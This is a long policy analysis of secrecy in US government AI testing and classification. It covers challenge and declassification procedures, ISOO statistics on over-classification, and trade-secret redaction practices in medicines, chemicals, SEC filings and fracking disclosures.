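The order does not exempt the results from freedom-of-information requests, so the usual rules on records requests still apply, and Hickok goes too far in saying that such requests cannot reach them. But the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress or the public, so a researcher would have little to base a request on.

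#### A framework nobody can read

The rules for taking part are also secret, even though the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Officials met an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

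The secrecy around the AI framework has led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, September 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

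The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* expresses less concern. It concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the science of AI safety is too immature for the government to be hiding a reliable test. According to the column, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

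That is a reasonable defence of keeping findings secret, but a poor one for keeping the rules secret. A foreign spy gains little from learning how a company applies to take part or how long a review lasts, while the public needs those facts to judge whether officials treat companies equally.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades the government published the technical thresholds that brought encryption and computer hardware under its rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants a public threshold for AI too, based on computing power or particular abilities.

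The comparison is imperfect because anyone can check the length of an encryption key, but developers who cannot see the NSA's test cannot tell whether their model meets a threshold of "40% on the NSA's test". A public threshold would have to use something developers can measure themselves, and that measure might miss a small but dangerous model. The government could address this by publishing a rough threshold for automatic review while keeping the power to examine other models.

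Officials can also withhold technical details without announcing a classification decision. On December 2, 2026, three US cybersecurity agencies confirmed that AI developers had recently made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems but said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Withholding the names is easy to defend while engineers are still replacing vulnerable systems. The statement would be more useful if it gave a date by which the agencies would release more information.

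### Will much AI research become classified?

The documents show that the government wants classified tests of hacking ability and has arrangements to run classified tests with several leading developers, but not how much AI safety research is now classified. No public rule classifies frontier AI evaluations in general.

Some commentators expect secrecy to grow. A Lawfare commentary warns that AI governance could come to depend on classified benchmarks and contract clauses that outsiders can only partly see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the classified threshold as part of a broader shift towards treating access to advanced AI as a security question. Both are plausible readings of events in 2026, but neither measures how much research has become secret.

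Current law would make it difficult to classify AI safety research wholesale. Most of the research takes place in private companies and universities, outside the government control that Executive Order 13526 requires for classification. To classify it, officials would have to bring it under government contracts or joint projects, or Congress would have to pass a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act. Contracts are the more likely route, because they don't require a vote in Congress and companies want the business.

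### Twenty-five years is too long for most test results

An official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassifying it. If the official cannot choose an earlier one, the default is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Records with permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they reach 25 years old, unless an exemption applies. Exemptions cover information such as current vulnerabilities and information that would help with weapons of mass destruction, and can extend secrecy to 50 years or more. Records without such historical value can stay classified until the agency destroys them.

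A report classified in December 2026 could stay secret until December 2036 under the ten-year default, or until December 31, 2051 under the 25-year rule. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the testing order, calls 90 days "more than an entire product cycle" for AI models. At that pace, developers would go through at least 40 cycles in 10 years and 100 in 25.

A simple example shows how much a long wait can cost. Suppose publishing a score today would bring a benefit of B and do four times as much harm. The harm halves every six months as defences improve, while the benefit halves every year as people stop using the model. After t years, the net benefit of publishing is

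B × 2^(−t) − 4B × 2^(−2t).

Publishing the score within the first two years does more harm than good. The net benefit peaks at three years, at about 6% of B, and falls to about 0.1% of B by ten years, because by then the score is almost harmless and almost useless. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern occurs whenever the danger and the value both fade quickly.

Some test material, such as a protocol for making a virus, deserves much longer protection. A developer cannot repair every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download, so a method of defeating its safeguards may stay dangerous as long as people use the model. Test questions may need protection as long as agencies use them.

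Information can stay classified past its official declassification date. Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* describes the declassification system as broken. Political leaders can declassify information much faster when they want to. In July 2026, President Trump said that Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools or get people killed. When leaders decide what to release, the government can also publish flattering results and keep the others secret.

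The existing order already lets an official set a score to become public one year after the model's release, or when the developer retires the model. But a report that draws on several classified sources takes the latest release date among them, so one paragraph from a 25-year intelligence assessment could delay the whole report until 2051. The order directs officials to put classified material in a separate addendum where practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document. For an AI test, the addendum could hold the intelligence and the dangerous answers, while a public report gives the number of questions, the testing conditions and, once its release date arrives, the score.

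## Challenging government classification, and what the results show

An official who puts a test score in a classified addendum may overestimate the danger of releasing it. Unlike most AI companies, the US government has standing procedures for objecting to such decisions. People who already have access to the information can challenge its classification, and members of the public can request a declassification review. Appeals from both procedures go to the same panel, while CUI markings have a separate procedure. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, has published results for some of these procedures, but the results are easy to misread.

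### Challenges from inside

Only an "authorized holder" can bring a formal classification challenge. The federal regulation in eCFR's *Classification* applies that term to anyone with approved access to the specific information, including people outside the agency that classified it. That should include a cleared engineer at an AI company who reads an agency's classified report on the company's model.

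The engineer writes to an official who has classification authority over the report. She only has to ask why a paragraph is classified, or why it is Secret rather than Confidential.

If she sends her challenge on March 1, 2027, the agency has 60 days, until April 30, to answer in writing or to acknowledge the challenge and give a date for its answer. If she has heard nothing more after 120 days, on June 29, she can go straight to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. She must do so within another 60 days, by August 28. If the agency refuses her challenge, she must first appeal inside the agency. She can go to the panel if the agency refuses again or leaves her appeal unanswered for 90 days, and the paragraph stays classified throughout this process.

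Some agencies take longer. The CIA's own rule, also in the eCFR, counts the 60 and 120 days as business days, so a challenger there may wait about five and a half months before the lack of a response gives her a right to appeal.

A challenge can be useful even if it fails, because it can produce a written explanation of the decision to classify. Officials don't have to write down the expected damage when they classify something, but they must be able to defend the decision in writing if someone challenges it. Goitein and Shapiro wanted a written explanation for every decision, not just those that are challenged.

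ISOO's *Classification Challenges* says agencies must also protect good-faith challengers from retribution and have an impartial official or panel review their challenges. But the rule sets out no remedy for a challenger whose agency retaliates. California's SB 53 is more specific, since it makes the employer prove that it had legitimate reasons for firing someone. The classification rule also has no option to challenge anonymously. It encourages people to ask informally first, which is less risky, but these inquiries aren't counted as formal challenges.

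Several kinds of dispute fall outside the procedure. An agency can decline to reconsider information that someone challenged in the past two years or that is the subject of a lawsuit. A former official who submits a manuscript for government approval must use a different process. The panel also has no power over Restricted Data, so it could not rule on a nuclear weapon design that an AI model produced.

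One condition for appealing to the panel is unclear. The National Archives' *Classification Challenges* says the panel will not consider information that it or a federal court has reviewed in the past two years. The regulation, as reproduced in Lexaris' *32 CFR Part 2003*, instead excludes information that has gone through a freedom-of-information or declassification review in that time. Under that wording, a journalist's unsuccessful request for the report could block the engineer's appeal. A regulation normally takes precedence over a guidance page, so a challenger should plan for the stricter condition.

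### Requests from outside

Someone without a clearance can ask an agency for a mandatory declassification review. The request must describe the record well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal 2010 notes that some researchers prefer these reviews to freedom-of-information requests because they are less likely to end in a lawsuit. Mandatory declassification review also covers presidential papers that the Freedom of Information Act does not.

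The agency has a year to make its first decision and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. If it misses either deadline, the requester can appeal to the panel under eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions*.

A patient requester can easily miss the chance to appeal. Suppose a researcher asks for a test report on January 4, 2027, and hears nothing. The agency's one-year deadline passes on January 4, 2028, and she then has 60 days, until March 4, to appeal the lack of a response. If she doesn't appeal until summer, the panel can reject her appeal as late, and she may have to wait for the agency to decide.

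The researcher must also choose between the panel and the courts. The panel will not hear an appeal while a federal case about the same information is pending, or within two years of a review by a court or the panel. It therefore makes sense to try the panel first if cost matters most, or to sue first if speed matters more.

People inside and outside government can also complain to ISOO, whose *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists acting on such complaints among the office's duties. If ISOO finds a violation, it can require the agency responsible to declassify the information. An outsider who has never seen the document will find it hard to show a violation, but a guide or summary might reveal one.

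### Who sits on the appeals panel

The panel's permanent members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can send a voting member when the panel considers CIA information. Most of these bodies classify a lot of material themselves, so the panel isn't independent of the classification system, even though it is independent of the official who applied the label.

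The voting rules also favour secrecy slightly. The panel needs five members to meet and a majority of those present to overrule an agency. If five attend, three must vote for release, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the agency. If the agency loses, its head has 60 days to ask the President to reverse the decision.

### Challenging a CUI marking

Authorised holders can also challenge a CUI marking. Under eCFR's *CUI Program Management*, every agency must acknowledge the challenge, give an expected timetable and contact details for the official who will decide, and let the challenger explain the objection. Agencies must also allow anonymous challenges and protect challengers from retribution. NASA's *Anonymous CUI Challenge* is an online form that does not record usernames.

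The rule calls for a "timely" response but sets no number of days, so an agency's silence never triggers an automatic appeal. A challenger who cannot reach an agreement with the agency can refer the dispute to ISOO, which runs the CUI programme for the National Archives and can decide it. A long silence arguably counts as a failure to agree, but the rule does not settle the point. Either side can appeal ISOO's decision to the President through the White House budget office. Some agencies may not have a working procedure for challenges, because only about half had completed and implemented their CUI policies by the end of fiscal 2024.

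Members of the public have no equivalent right to challenge the marking, though they can still request the document under the Freedom of Information Act.

| | Classification challenge | Declassification review | CUI challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with authorised access | Members of the public | People with authorised access |
| Time for a first answer | 60 days, or a later date the agency names | One year | No fixed limit |
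| If the agency doesn't answer | Appeal to the panel after 120 days | Appeal to the panel after one year | No automatic appeal, but the challenger can refer the dispute to ISOO |
| Time for an internal appeal | 90 days | 180 days | No fixed limit |
| Who decides in the end | The panel, unless the President overrules it | The panel, unless the President overrules it | ISOO, with an appeal to the President |
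| Can the challenger stay anonymous? | No provision for it | No provision for it | Yes |

### What the number of challenges shows

Agencies reported 722 formal classification challenges in fiscal 2010, about twice the 356 reported the year before. They fully upheld the classification in 84% of cases and changed it in whole or in part in the other 16%, or about 116 cases. ISOO thought a healthy system would produce more challenges, and its inspectors had found that many people with access to classified information didn't know they could bring one.

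Few challenges reach the panel. It decided one in fiscal 2024, brought by someone with access to information from the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark the portions in more detail. That can be a partial success, because detailed markings let later writers reuse the harmless portions without copying the classification label.

Agencies reported 76,571,211 derivative classification decisions in fiscal 2010, so there was one challenge for about every 106,000 decisions and one successful challenge for about every 660,000. These ratios would mean that officials almost never made mistakes only if people challenged every mistake and each successful challenge represented one mistake.

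Neither assumption is reasonable. Many people didn't know about the procedure, and others probably saw little reason to dispute the label on a memo they could already read. A single challenge may also concern a fact that officials have copied into thousands of documents, and a challenge made in 2010 could be about a document from 2005.

The number of decisions is unreliable too. Agencies reported 23.2 million derivative decisions in fiscal 2008, 54.7 million in 2009 and 76.6 million in 2010. ISOO attributes the increase largely to a new instruction to count emails, web pages and other electronic material. Measured against the 2008 total, the 722 challenges would be one in 32,000 decisions instead of one in 106,000, even if officials had behaved the same way.

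### Why the reversal rate is no better

The 16% reversal rate at least comes from cases that somebody examined. But people choose which labels to challenge, so the rate can be far above or below the true share of labels that are wrong.

Let w be the share of all labels that are wrong, and let k be how many times likelier people are to challenge a wrong label than a right one. If the reviewers never make a mistake, the reversal rate R follows from

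R / (1 − R) = k × w / (1 − w).

With R at 16%, the left side of the equation is about 0.19. If people are ten times as likely to challenge a wrong label as a right one, about 2% of all labels are wrong. That share rises to 16% if they challenge both equally often, and to about 66% if they are one-tenth as likely to challenge a wrong label.

The last case could happen because people have the most reason to challenge a label that stops them from sharing something important, and important information is more likely to deserve protection. Hardly anyone will write a formal letter to challenge needless secrecy about something trivial.

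The reviewers also make mistakes, and at the first stage they work for the agency that applied the label. If agencies accepted only half of the challenges they should, a reversal rate of 16% would mean that 32% of the challenges were justified. The 722 challenges are therefore consistent both with a system that rarely makes mistakes and with one that gets most labels wrong.

### The panel's record

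The appeals panel has overruled agencies, at least in part, on most of the documents it has decided. Nearly all of its decisions come from public requests for declassification review. The table counts documents rather than appeals, and its first row includes fiscal 2010.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Upheld | Agency overruled at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
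| May 1996 to September 2010 | 1,053 | 266 | 424 | 363 | 66% |
| Fiscal 2010 | 212 | 78 | 67 | 67 | 68% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

The panel's members come mostly from national security bodies and have little reason to release information recklessly, yet they have found more to release in about two-thirds of the documents they have examined. This is good evidence that agencies often keep information classified longer than they should.

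Requesters pick documents they think the government could safely release, and only persistent requesters reach the panel, so the results don't show that two-thirds of all classified documents are over-classified. A partial release may also be only a few lines. In fiscal 2024, the six documents released in part had 258 pages in total, while the twenty released in full had 140.

The increase to 79% doesn't mean much either. The 33 documents came from only 14 appeals, and 18 of the documents came from a single appeal about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. A different mix of appeals could easily have produced a much lower figure.

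A document's age can also affect an appeal. In one appeal, the panel released in full documents about US involvement in Laos in 1961. The official who classified them in the early 1960s may have been right to do so, but the panel's decision shows that the label was no longer necessary in 2024, which makes this over-designation by duration. A recent AI test report might be less likely to be released than these old papers were, even if officials had classified it more carelessly.

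#### What agencies release when someone asks

Most requests never reach the panel because agencies release a great deal themselves. Between fiscal 1996 and 2010, they reviewed about 3.4 million pages in response to public requests. They released 63% in full and 29% in part, and withheld 8% completely.

Requesters who appealed within the agency often got more information. Agencies processed appeals covering 69,885 pages in those years, equal to about 5% of the pages they had withheld at least in part on first review. They released information from 61% of the appealed pages. The same agencies had withheld this information earlier, so their first reviews were probably too cautious, though some of it may have become less sensitive in the meantime.

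Routine reviews of old records avoid part of the selection problem because requesters don't pick the pages. Agencies reviewed 53.1 million pages this way in fiscal 2010 and released 29.1 million, or 55%. That is lower than the share of requested pages they released at least in part, as one would expect if requesters choose well. The total includes 1.9 million pages that agencies reviewed for early, discretionary release, and they released less than 10% of those. Officials may have been too timid, but these results give little support to the claim that nearly everything in the files is harmless.

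### A backlog of 1,200 appeals

The right to appeal is much less useful when appeals go undecided. The panel had about 1,200 cases waiting in fiscal 2024. It received 34 new ones, decided 14 and closed 44 others because they did not qualify or the requesters had withdrawn them. The backlog therefore shrank by 24 cases, and at that rate it would take about 50 years to clear. The Laos appeal has a case number from 2014, so the requester probably waited about a decade.

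In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), ISOO's director wrote that the backlog was still above 1,200 that August. More than half of it came from agencies missing their own deadlines. An agency that ignores a request therefore passes the work to a panel that can take years to do it, and the information stays secret in the meantime.

New procedures from ISOO (2026) let the panel send such cases back to the agency. The panel has 30 days to notify the agency, which then gets another year to make a first decision or another 180 days to decide an internal appeal. If a researcher asked for a report in January 2024, appealed after a year of silence, and then waited two years for the panel to return the case, she could still have no first decision in February 2028, four years after her request.

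There is a reasonable case for returning these appeals, because the agency has the specialists who understand the document and a small panel cannot make the first decision in more than 600 cases. The case stays on the panel's list and the panel's staff will monitor it, but the procedures set no penalty for an agency that misses the second deadline. If the agency fails to answer again, it would be better for the panel to decide the case promptly without the agency's advice.

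Another part of the new procedures is more promising. The panel's decisions set precedents, and agencies must update their classification guides to match. The panel also plans to look for cases that could settle a whole category at once. For example, if it ruled that the number of questions in an AI test was not secret, agencies would have to take that into account in later decisions, even when nobody had appealed.

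### What inspections find

Inspections have a big advantage over challenges because they can cover labels that nobody has complained about. In fiscal 2024, ISOO examined nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found eight deficient in some way.

Most of the faults concerned what a guide must contain. Two guides lacked a signature or did not properly name the responsible official. Two did not give a classification level for each piece of information, and one did not properly specify when secrecy should end. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.

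The figure of eight out of nine (89%) doesn't measure over-classification, because an unsigned guide can still set the right level for every fact and a complete guide can set every level too high. It also doesn't show how many documents each guide affected. Agencies had 2,475 guides in fiscal 2010, so nine from three organisations would be a tiny sample even if ISOO had picked them at random.

Some of these faults could still lead to needless secrecy. If a guide leaves the decision to an analyst who fears blame for a leak, the analyst will probably choose the higher level. Without a proper end date, a label can outlast its purpose. Guides also go out of date. A quarter of those in use in fiscal 2010 had not been updated in more than five years, down from 46% the year before.

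In fiscal 2024, one agency's classification guide met the requirements, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed there used it or knew it existed.

#### A sample of 161 documents

ISOO also inspected 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in about 55 of them (34%). The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents had the wrong classification duration or did not correctly identify who had classified the information or where the classification came from.

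A missing source list makes a label harder to challenge, because a reader can't trace the marking back to the original decision and check whether the copier followed it correctly. A duration that is too long can directly cause over-designation. But a document without a source list may still be correctly classified, so the share of over-classified documents could be much lower than 34%. It could also be higher, because a correctly formatted document may repeat a bad decision from a guide.

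ISOO's inspectors check documents for both over- and under-classification, but the office published only the combined error rate. Separate rates would have been far more useful. Even those could not have represented the whole government, because four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, and the inspectors had trouble finding enough documents to review. At one agency, many of the supposed classified documents turned out to be email replies and forwards.

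### Where the estimates of 50% to 90% come from

Writers on secrecy often claim that between 50% and 90% of classified information does not need protection. These numbers come from officials' impressions, not from audits.

The lower figure comes from a congressional hearing in August 2004. Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, put over-classification at about half when the chairman pressed her for a number. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, told the same hearing that it was probably more than half. His estimate included information that met the formal criteria for classification but that he thought officials should have left unclassified.

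Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be secret. The 90% figure comes from Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan. The Moynihan Commission quoted his estimate that only 10% of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets.

None of these estimates came with a sample that others could check. They also describe different things. Kean was judging the papers he had read for one inquiry, McDaniel was talking about officials' reasons for classifying, and Leonard was asking whether secrecy was wise as well as permissible. Presenting them as a range makes them look like measurements of the same quantity.

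The estimates still deserve some weight because Haave and Leonard were responsible for parts of the system and had little to gain by exaggerating its failures. In his 2025 letter to the President, ISOO's current director also described over-classification as a longstanding, systemic problem, but he gave no percentage.

The 16% reversal rate gives a rough way to test claims about how many labels are wrong. For half of all labels to be wrong, people would have to be about five times more likely to challenge a right label than a wrong one, or agencies would have to accept only about a third of justified challenges. Either is believable, and a mixture of the two is more so. For 90% to be wrong, people would have to be almost fifty times more likely to challenge a right label, or agencies would have to accept fewer than one in five justified challenges. That is possible, but such a strong claim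 needs better evidence than one official's impression.

### Secrets that nobody marked

Officials also leave some sensitive information unlabeled or give it too low a label. Under the challenge rules, someone with access can ask why information is *not* classified and can report unmarked CUI. ISOO's count of successful challenges does not separate these cases, so some of the 116 in fiscal 2010 may have led to more secrecy.

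In fiscal 2010, ISOO inspected declassification reviews at 15 agencies, looking for documents in which reviewers had missed another agency's secret and documents they had withheld on grounds their agency was not allowed to use. Inspectors found no missed secrets in their sample, but they found improper withholding at four agencies. This suggests that reviewers of old records were more likely to withhold too much than too little. It is weaker evidence about new documents, where an official may not yet know which details are dangerous.

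In fiscal 2024, three organisations and one individual outside government told ISOO they had found potentially classified records in their possession. These cases show that sensitive papers leave official control, but the cause may have been poor storage rather than a missing label. The four reports are also a poor guide to the total number of cases, because people who don't recognise a record as sensitive won't report it.

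A better audit would have independent reviewers examine a random sample of classified documents and another of unmarked ones from the same offices. With 400 classified documents, the margin of error on the share with excessive labels would be at most about five percentage points. If the reviewers found no missed secrets in 400 unmarked documents, the true rate would probably be below 0.75%, but an office with a million such documents could still have as many as 7,500 unprotected secrets.

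## What other industries show about excessive trade-secret claims

ISOO has not published an audit like that, but regulators in other industries have come closer to one. Companies have to disclose information about medicines, chemicals, contracts and oil wells, but can claim that some of it is commercially secret. European medicines officials rule on every claim before publication. US chemicals officials review many claims after companies file them. In 2019, US securities officials stopped approving redactions in advance. In most oil and gas states, hardly anyone checks the claims.

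### Medicines: a ruling on every redaction

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they ask to sell a medicine in the EU. Under its Policy 0070, a company proposes each commercial redaction and gives a reason, and the agency accepts or rejects the proposal. To qualify for redaction, the information must not already be public, and its release must threaten the company's legitimate economic interests. EMA's *Clinical data publication* says that clinical data generally do not meet this test.

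EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the policy's first year, when the agency published documents from 54 applications. Companies proposed 454 redactions, counting repeated items once per document. EMA rejected 76% of them. In the end, companies redacted commercial information on 134 of 1,308,244 pages, or about 0.01%.

EMA rejected most of the companies' claims, but so few pages were redacted mainly because the companies had asked to redact little text. They proposed no commercial redactions at all in 26 of the 54 applications. Even if EMA had accepted all 454 proposals, only about 0.04% of the pages would have been redacted, assuming the rejected proposals took up as much space as the accepted ones.

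EMA could give more than one reason for a rejection. In the 345 rejected cases, it most often found that the company's justification was insufficient (216) or that the information was already public (172). Less often, it found that the information contained nothing innovative (61), that the public interest favoured release (57) or that the justification was irrelevant (50).

At least 172 of the 454 proposals (38%) were clearly excessive, because the information was already public and so could not be secret. EMA inferred that companies were not routinely checking what was already public, which sounds more like carelessness than concealment. The rejections for insufficient justification are harder to interpret, because a company can argue badly for a real secret. The rate of over-designation among the proposals was therefore probably between 38% and 76%.

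The 109 proposals that EMA accepted were mostly specific. They included details of laboratory methods, plans for future research, terms agreed with suppliers, and the composition and manufacture of the product.

These figures come from a year when companies were still learning the rules, and later rejection rates may have been lower. But a lower rate would not necessarily mean that companies had become more open. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others that the safest way to protect confidential information was to leave it out of the report.

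Reviewing every proposal also took a lot of work. EMA sent back 26% of the initial submissions, most often because companies had named their files incorrectly, and 35% of the final versions arrived unfit to publish. The agency gave 33 companies individual help with their first submission, but it still lacked the staff to meet the policy's deadline of 60 days after a medicine's approval. EMA later suspended the policy. When it resumed the policy, it set a new deadline of 120 days after its scientific committee gives an opinion, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*.

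### Chemicals: from a few challenges to thousands of rulings

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a notice before they make a new chemical. Until 2016, they could usually claim confidentiality without giving reasons, and the claim had no end date. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of these notices contained information claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year because challenges took so much staff time. Companies withdrew nearly all the challenged claims.

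Those withdrawals suggest that EPA could easily find weak claims, but they are weak evidence about the rest, because an agency that has the resources for only 14 challenges a year will presumably pick claims it expects to defeat.

Congress changed the system in 2016. Companies must now substantiate most claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews and justifies them. Within 90 days, EPA must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market and a representative sample of at least a quarter of most other claims. If it denies a claim, EPA must explain why in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal court.

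At first, EPA denied very few claims. Its count for June 2019, reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, lists 523 cases approved in full, 34 approved in part and 15 denied, ten of which companies could still appeal. In *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, complained that EPA had used the same boilerplate to explain 608 approvals. Readers could not tell what kind of information most of the claims covered.

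EPA's record was very different by April 2025. Its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 6,483 cases approved in full, 1,168 approved in part and 3,042 denied, so EPA had rejected at least part of the claim in 39% of decided cases. Since EPA's October 2024 count, denials had risen by 196 and full approvals by 150.

The share of cases denied in full rose from under 3% to 28% in six years. Some of the increase must come from how EPA reviewed and counted claims, since companies probably did not become ten times as likely to make bad ones. In 2021 EPA began counting each chemical in a submission as a separate case, so a company that failed to justify its claims for thirty chemicals could account for thirty denials instead of one. The totals also combine companies that had no secret with companies that had one but did not justify their claim properly.

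Companies withdrew their claims in another 573 cases. EPA's table does not show how many of these it had questioned first.

The backlog is large, but its size is unclear because the table does not add up. EPA lists 17,364 cases under review and 10,693 decided, which is about 3,000 more than the 25,027 cases it says were subject to review. If the 25,027 is right, between about 7,500 and 14,300 cases were waiting, depending on whether that total includes cases EPA closed without a decision. Even 7,500 is a poor result for a system with a 90-day deadline. Software problems made the backlog worse, and in 2024 EPA sent out only 254 of 520 final decisions on one group of chemicals.

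Delay in resolving a secrecy claim favours the company that made it. When EPA denies a claim that a chemical's identity is confidential, it adds the name to the public list only after the time for an appeal has passed. Until then, the name is withheld from the public just as it would be if the claim were valid.

### Contracts: what happened after prior approval ended

Companies listed on US stock markets must publish their important contracts, but they can redact some terms. Before 2019, a company that wanted to redact a contract had to send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a full copy and justify each redaction in writing. Wilhelm and Byrne's *Silent Treatment* reports the SEC's own figures for 2014 to 2018. The SEC formally denied only one request. Companies withdrew 1% of requests after SEC staff decided the information was too important to hide, and staff approved 11% only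 after the company had narrowed or changed its redactions.

By that measure, companies asked for too much in about 12% of requests, far below EMA's 76%. The two rates measure different things, since one SEC request could cover many redactions, while EMA ruled on each item. Formal applications were also expensive to prepare, which probably discouraged companies from making weak claims, and the SEC may have been more lenient.

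Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts they file with the SEC without asking the agency first. The SEC's *New Rules and Procedures for Exhibits Containing Immaterial, Competitively Harmful Information* (2019) allows this if the information is immaterial to investors, its release would likely cause competitive harm, and the company marks what it leaves out. After the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision, the SEC replaced the harm test with a test of whether the company treats the information as private. It also dropped the expiry date, so these redactions last indefinitely. Staff still check some filings and can demand the full text.

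One SEC commissioner, Robert Jackson, objected that the change removed the staff's role "as gatekeepers", according to Pomerantz's *SEC Trims Public Company Disclosure Rules*. Four studies help show whether he was right to worry.

Wilhelm and Byrne searched a database of company filings for the standard phrases that announce redactions. They estimate that companies filed an average of 2,635 redacted documents a year from 2012 to 2018 and 4,247 in 2022, an increase of 61%. Growth in the number of contracts filed does not explain the rise, because the number of redacted documents per 100 contracts and merger agreements also rose, from 11 in 2018 to 19 in 2022. But Wilhelm and Byrne had to change their search terms when the rules changed, and they did not control for differences between companies.

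*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) also found more redaction after 2019. The increase was 23%, according to *Redacted* (2023), an account from SMU Cox, Yoon's business school. To test whether the hidden terms mattered to investors, the researchers compared filings of redacted and unredacted contracts. Share prices absorbed information more slowly in the 253 trading days after a redacted contract was filed, and insiders traded more around the filing.

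That is decent but not conclusive evidence that some of the redacted terms were important, since companies with many secrets may be harder to value for other reasons. After 2019, insider trading around redacted contracts increased further, but prices adjusted no more slowly than before.

*The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality* (Alferov, 2026), a newer doctoral dissertation, weakens the finding about 2019. It used a larger sample and followed companies for longer under the 2019 rules, and the increases in redaction and insider trading became smaller. Redaction did not increase again after the SEC dropped the harm test, and insider trading linked to redaction fell.

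*The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* (Han, 2026), also a dissertation, examines why companies redact. Han found that after 2019, redaction was less closely linked to product competition and more closely linked to needlessly complicated annual reports. The link to complicated reports remained after Han controlled for the complexity of the business itself. This is what one would expect if companies had begun using redactions to obscure information as well as to protect it, though a correlation cannot prove that.

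Some companies seem to have done this even when they needed approval. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022) summarises a study of the older requests. When few investors were betting against a company's shares, redactions tended to come before good results, which suggests the company was protecting something valuable. The researchers concluded that in other cases managers were hiding bad news.

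Redaction probably increased after 2019, but by an uncertain amount. The new rule covered public companies generally, so these before-and-after comparisons can't fully separate its effect from those of the pandemic or the 2021 merger boom. Some of the increase may be harmless. If applying costs $20,000 in legal fees, a company won't apply to protect a real secret worth $10,000, but it will redact that secret once redaction is nearly free.

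### Fracturing: secrecy with almost no checks

Oil and gas companies fracture rock by pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure. Many states require them to list the ingredients on FracFocus, a website that the Ground Water Protection Council runs with industry support. A company can write "proprietary" instead of identifying a chemical, and in most states officials do little or nothing to check such claims. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* adds that landowners could not challenge a claim through the state if the company had filed only with FracFocus.

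*Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) analyses forms from 2014 to 2022. The share with at least one ingredient withheld rose from 79.3% to 87.5%.

In the same study's figures, however, the average number of entries marked proprietary fell from about 5.4 per well in 2014 to 3.4 in 2022. Companies marked 149,141 entries for 27,662 wells in 2014 and 43,595 entries for 12,797 wells in 2022, not counting sand and similar solids. The average form therefore had fewer gaps, although a larger share of forms had at least one. This comparison is uncertain because one entry can stand for a mixture of several chemicals.

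Some of the information is missing for innocent reasons. The well's operator fills in the form, but the secret often belongs to a supplier, and the operator may not know what is in the product. Other gaps are errors. *A Red Flag On Disclosure Of Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals* (Environmental Defense Fund, 2012) found that 29% of the chemical identity numbers that companies reported in Texas in one month did not exist.

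#### A format that should have made secrecy unnecessary

The main commercial argument for secrecy was that a rival could copy a product if it knew the ingredients. In 2016 FracFocus tried to solve this by changing its default format. Companies would list their products in one place and all the chemicals in another, without showing which chemical belonged to which product.

*Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) examined 108,137 forms to see whether the new format reduced withholding. At first it did. In the third quarter of 2016, 76% of forms in the new format withheld something, compared with 93% of those in the old one. By the end of 2018, the new format was slightly worse, at 88% compared with 85%.

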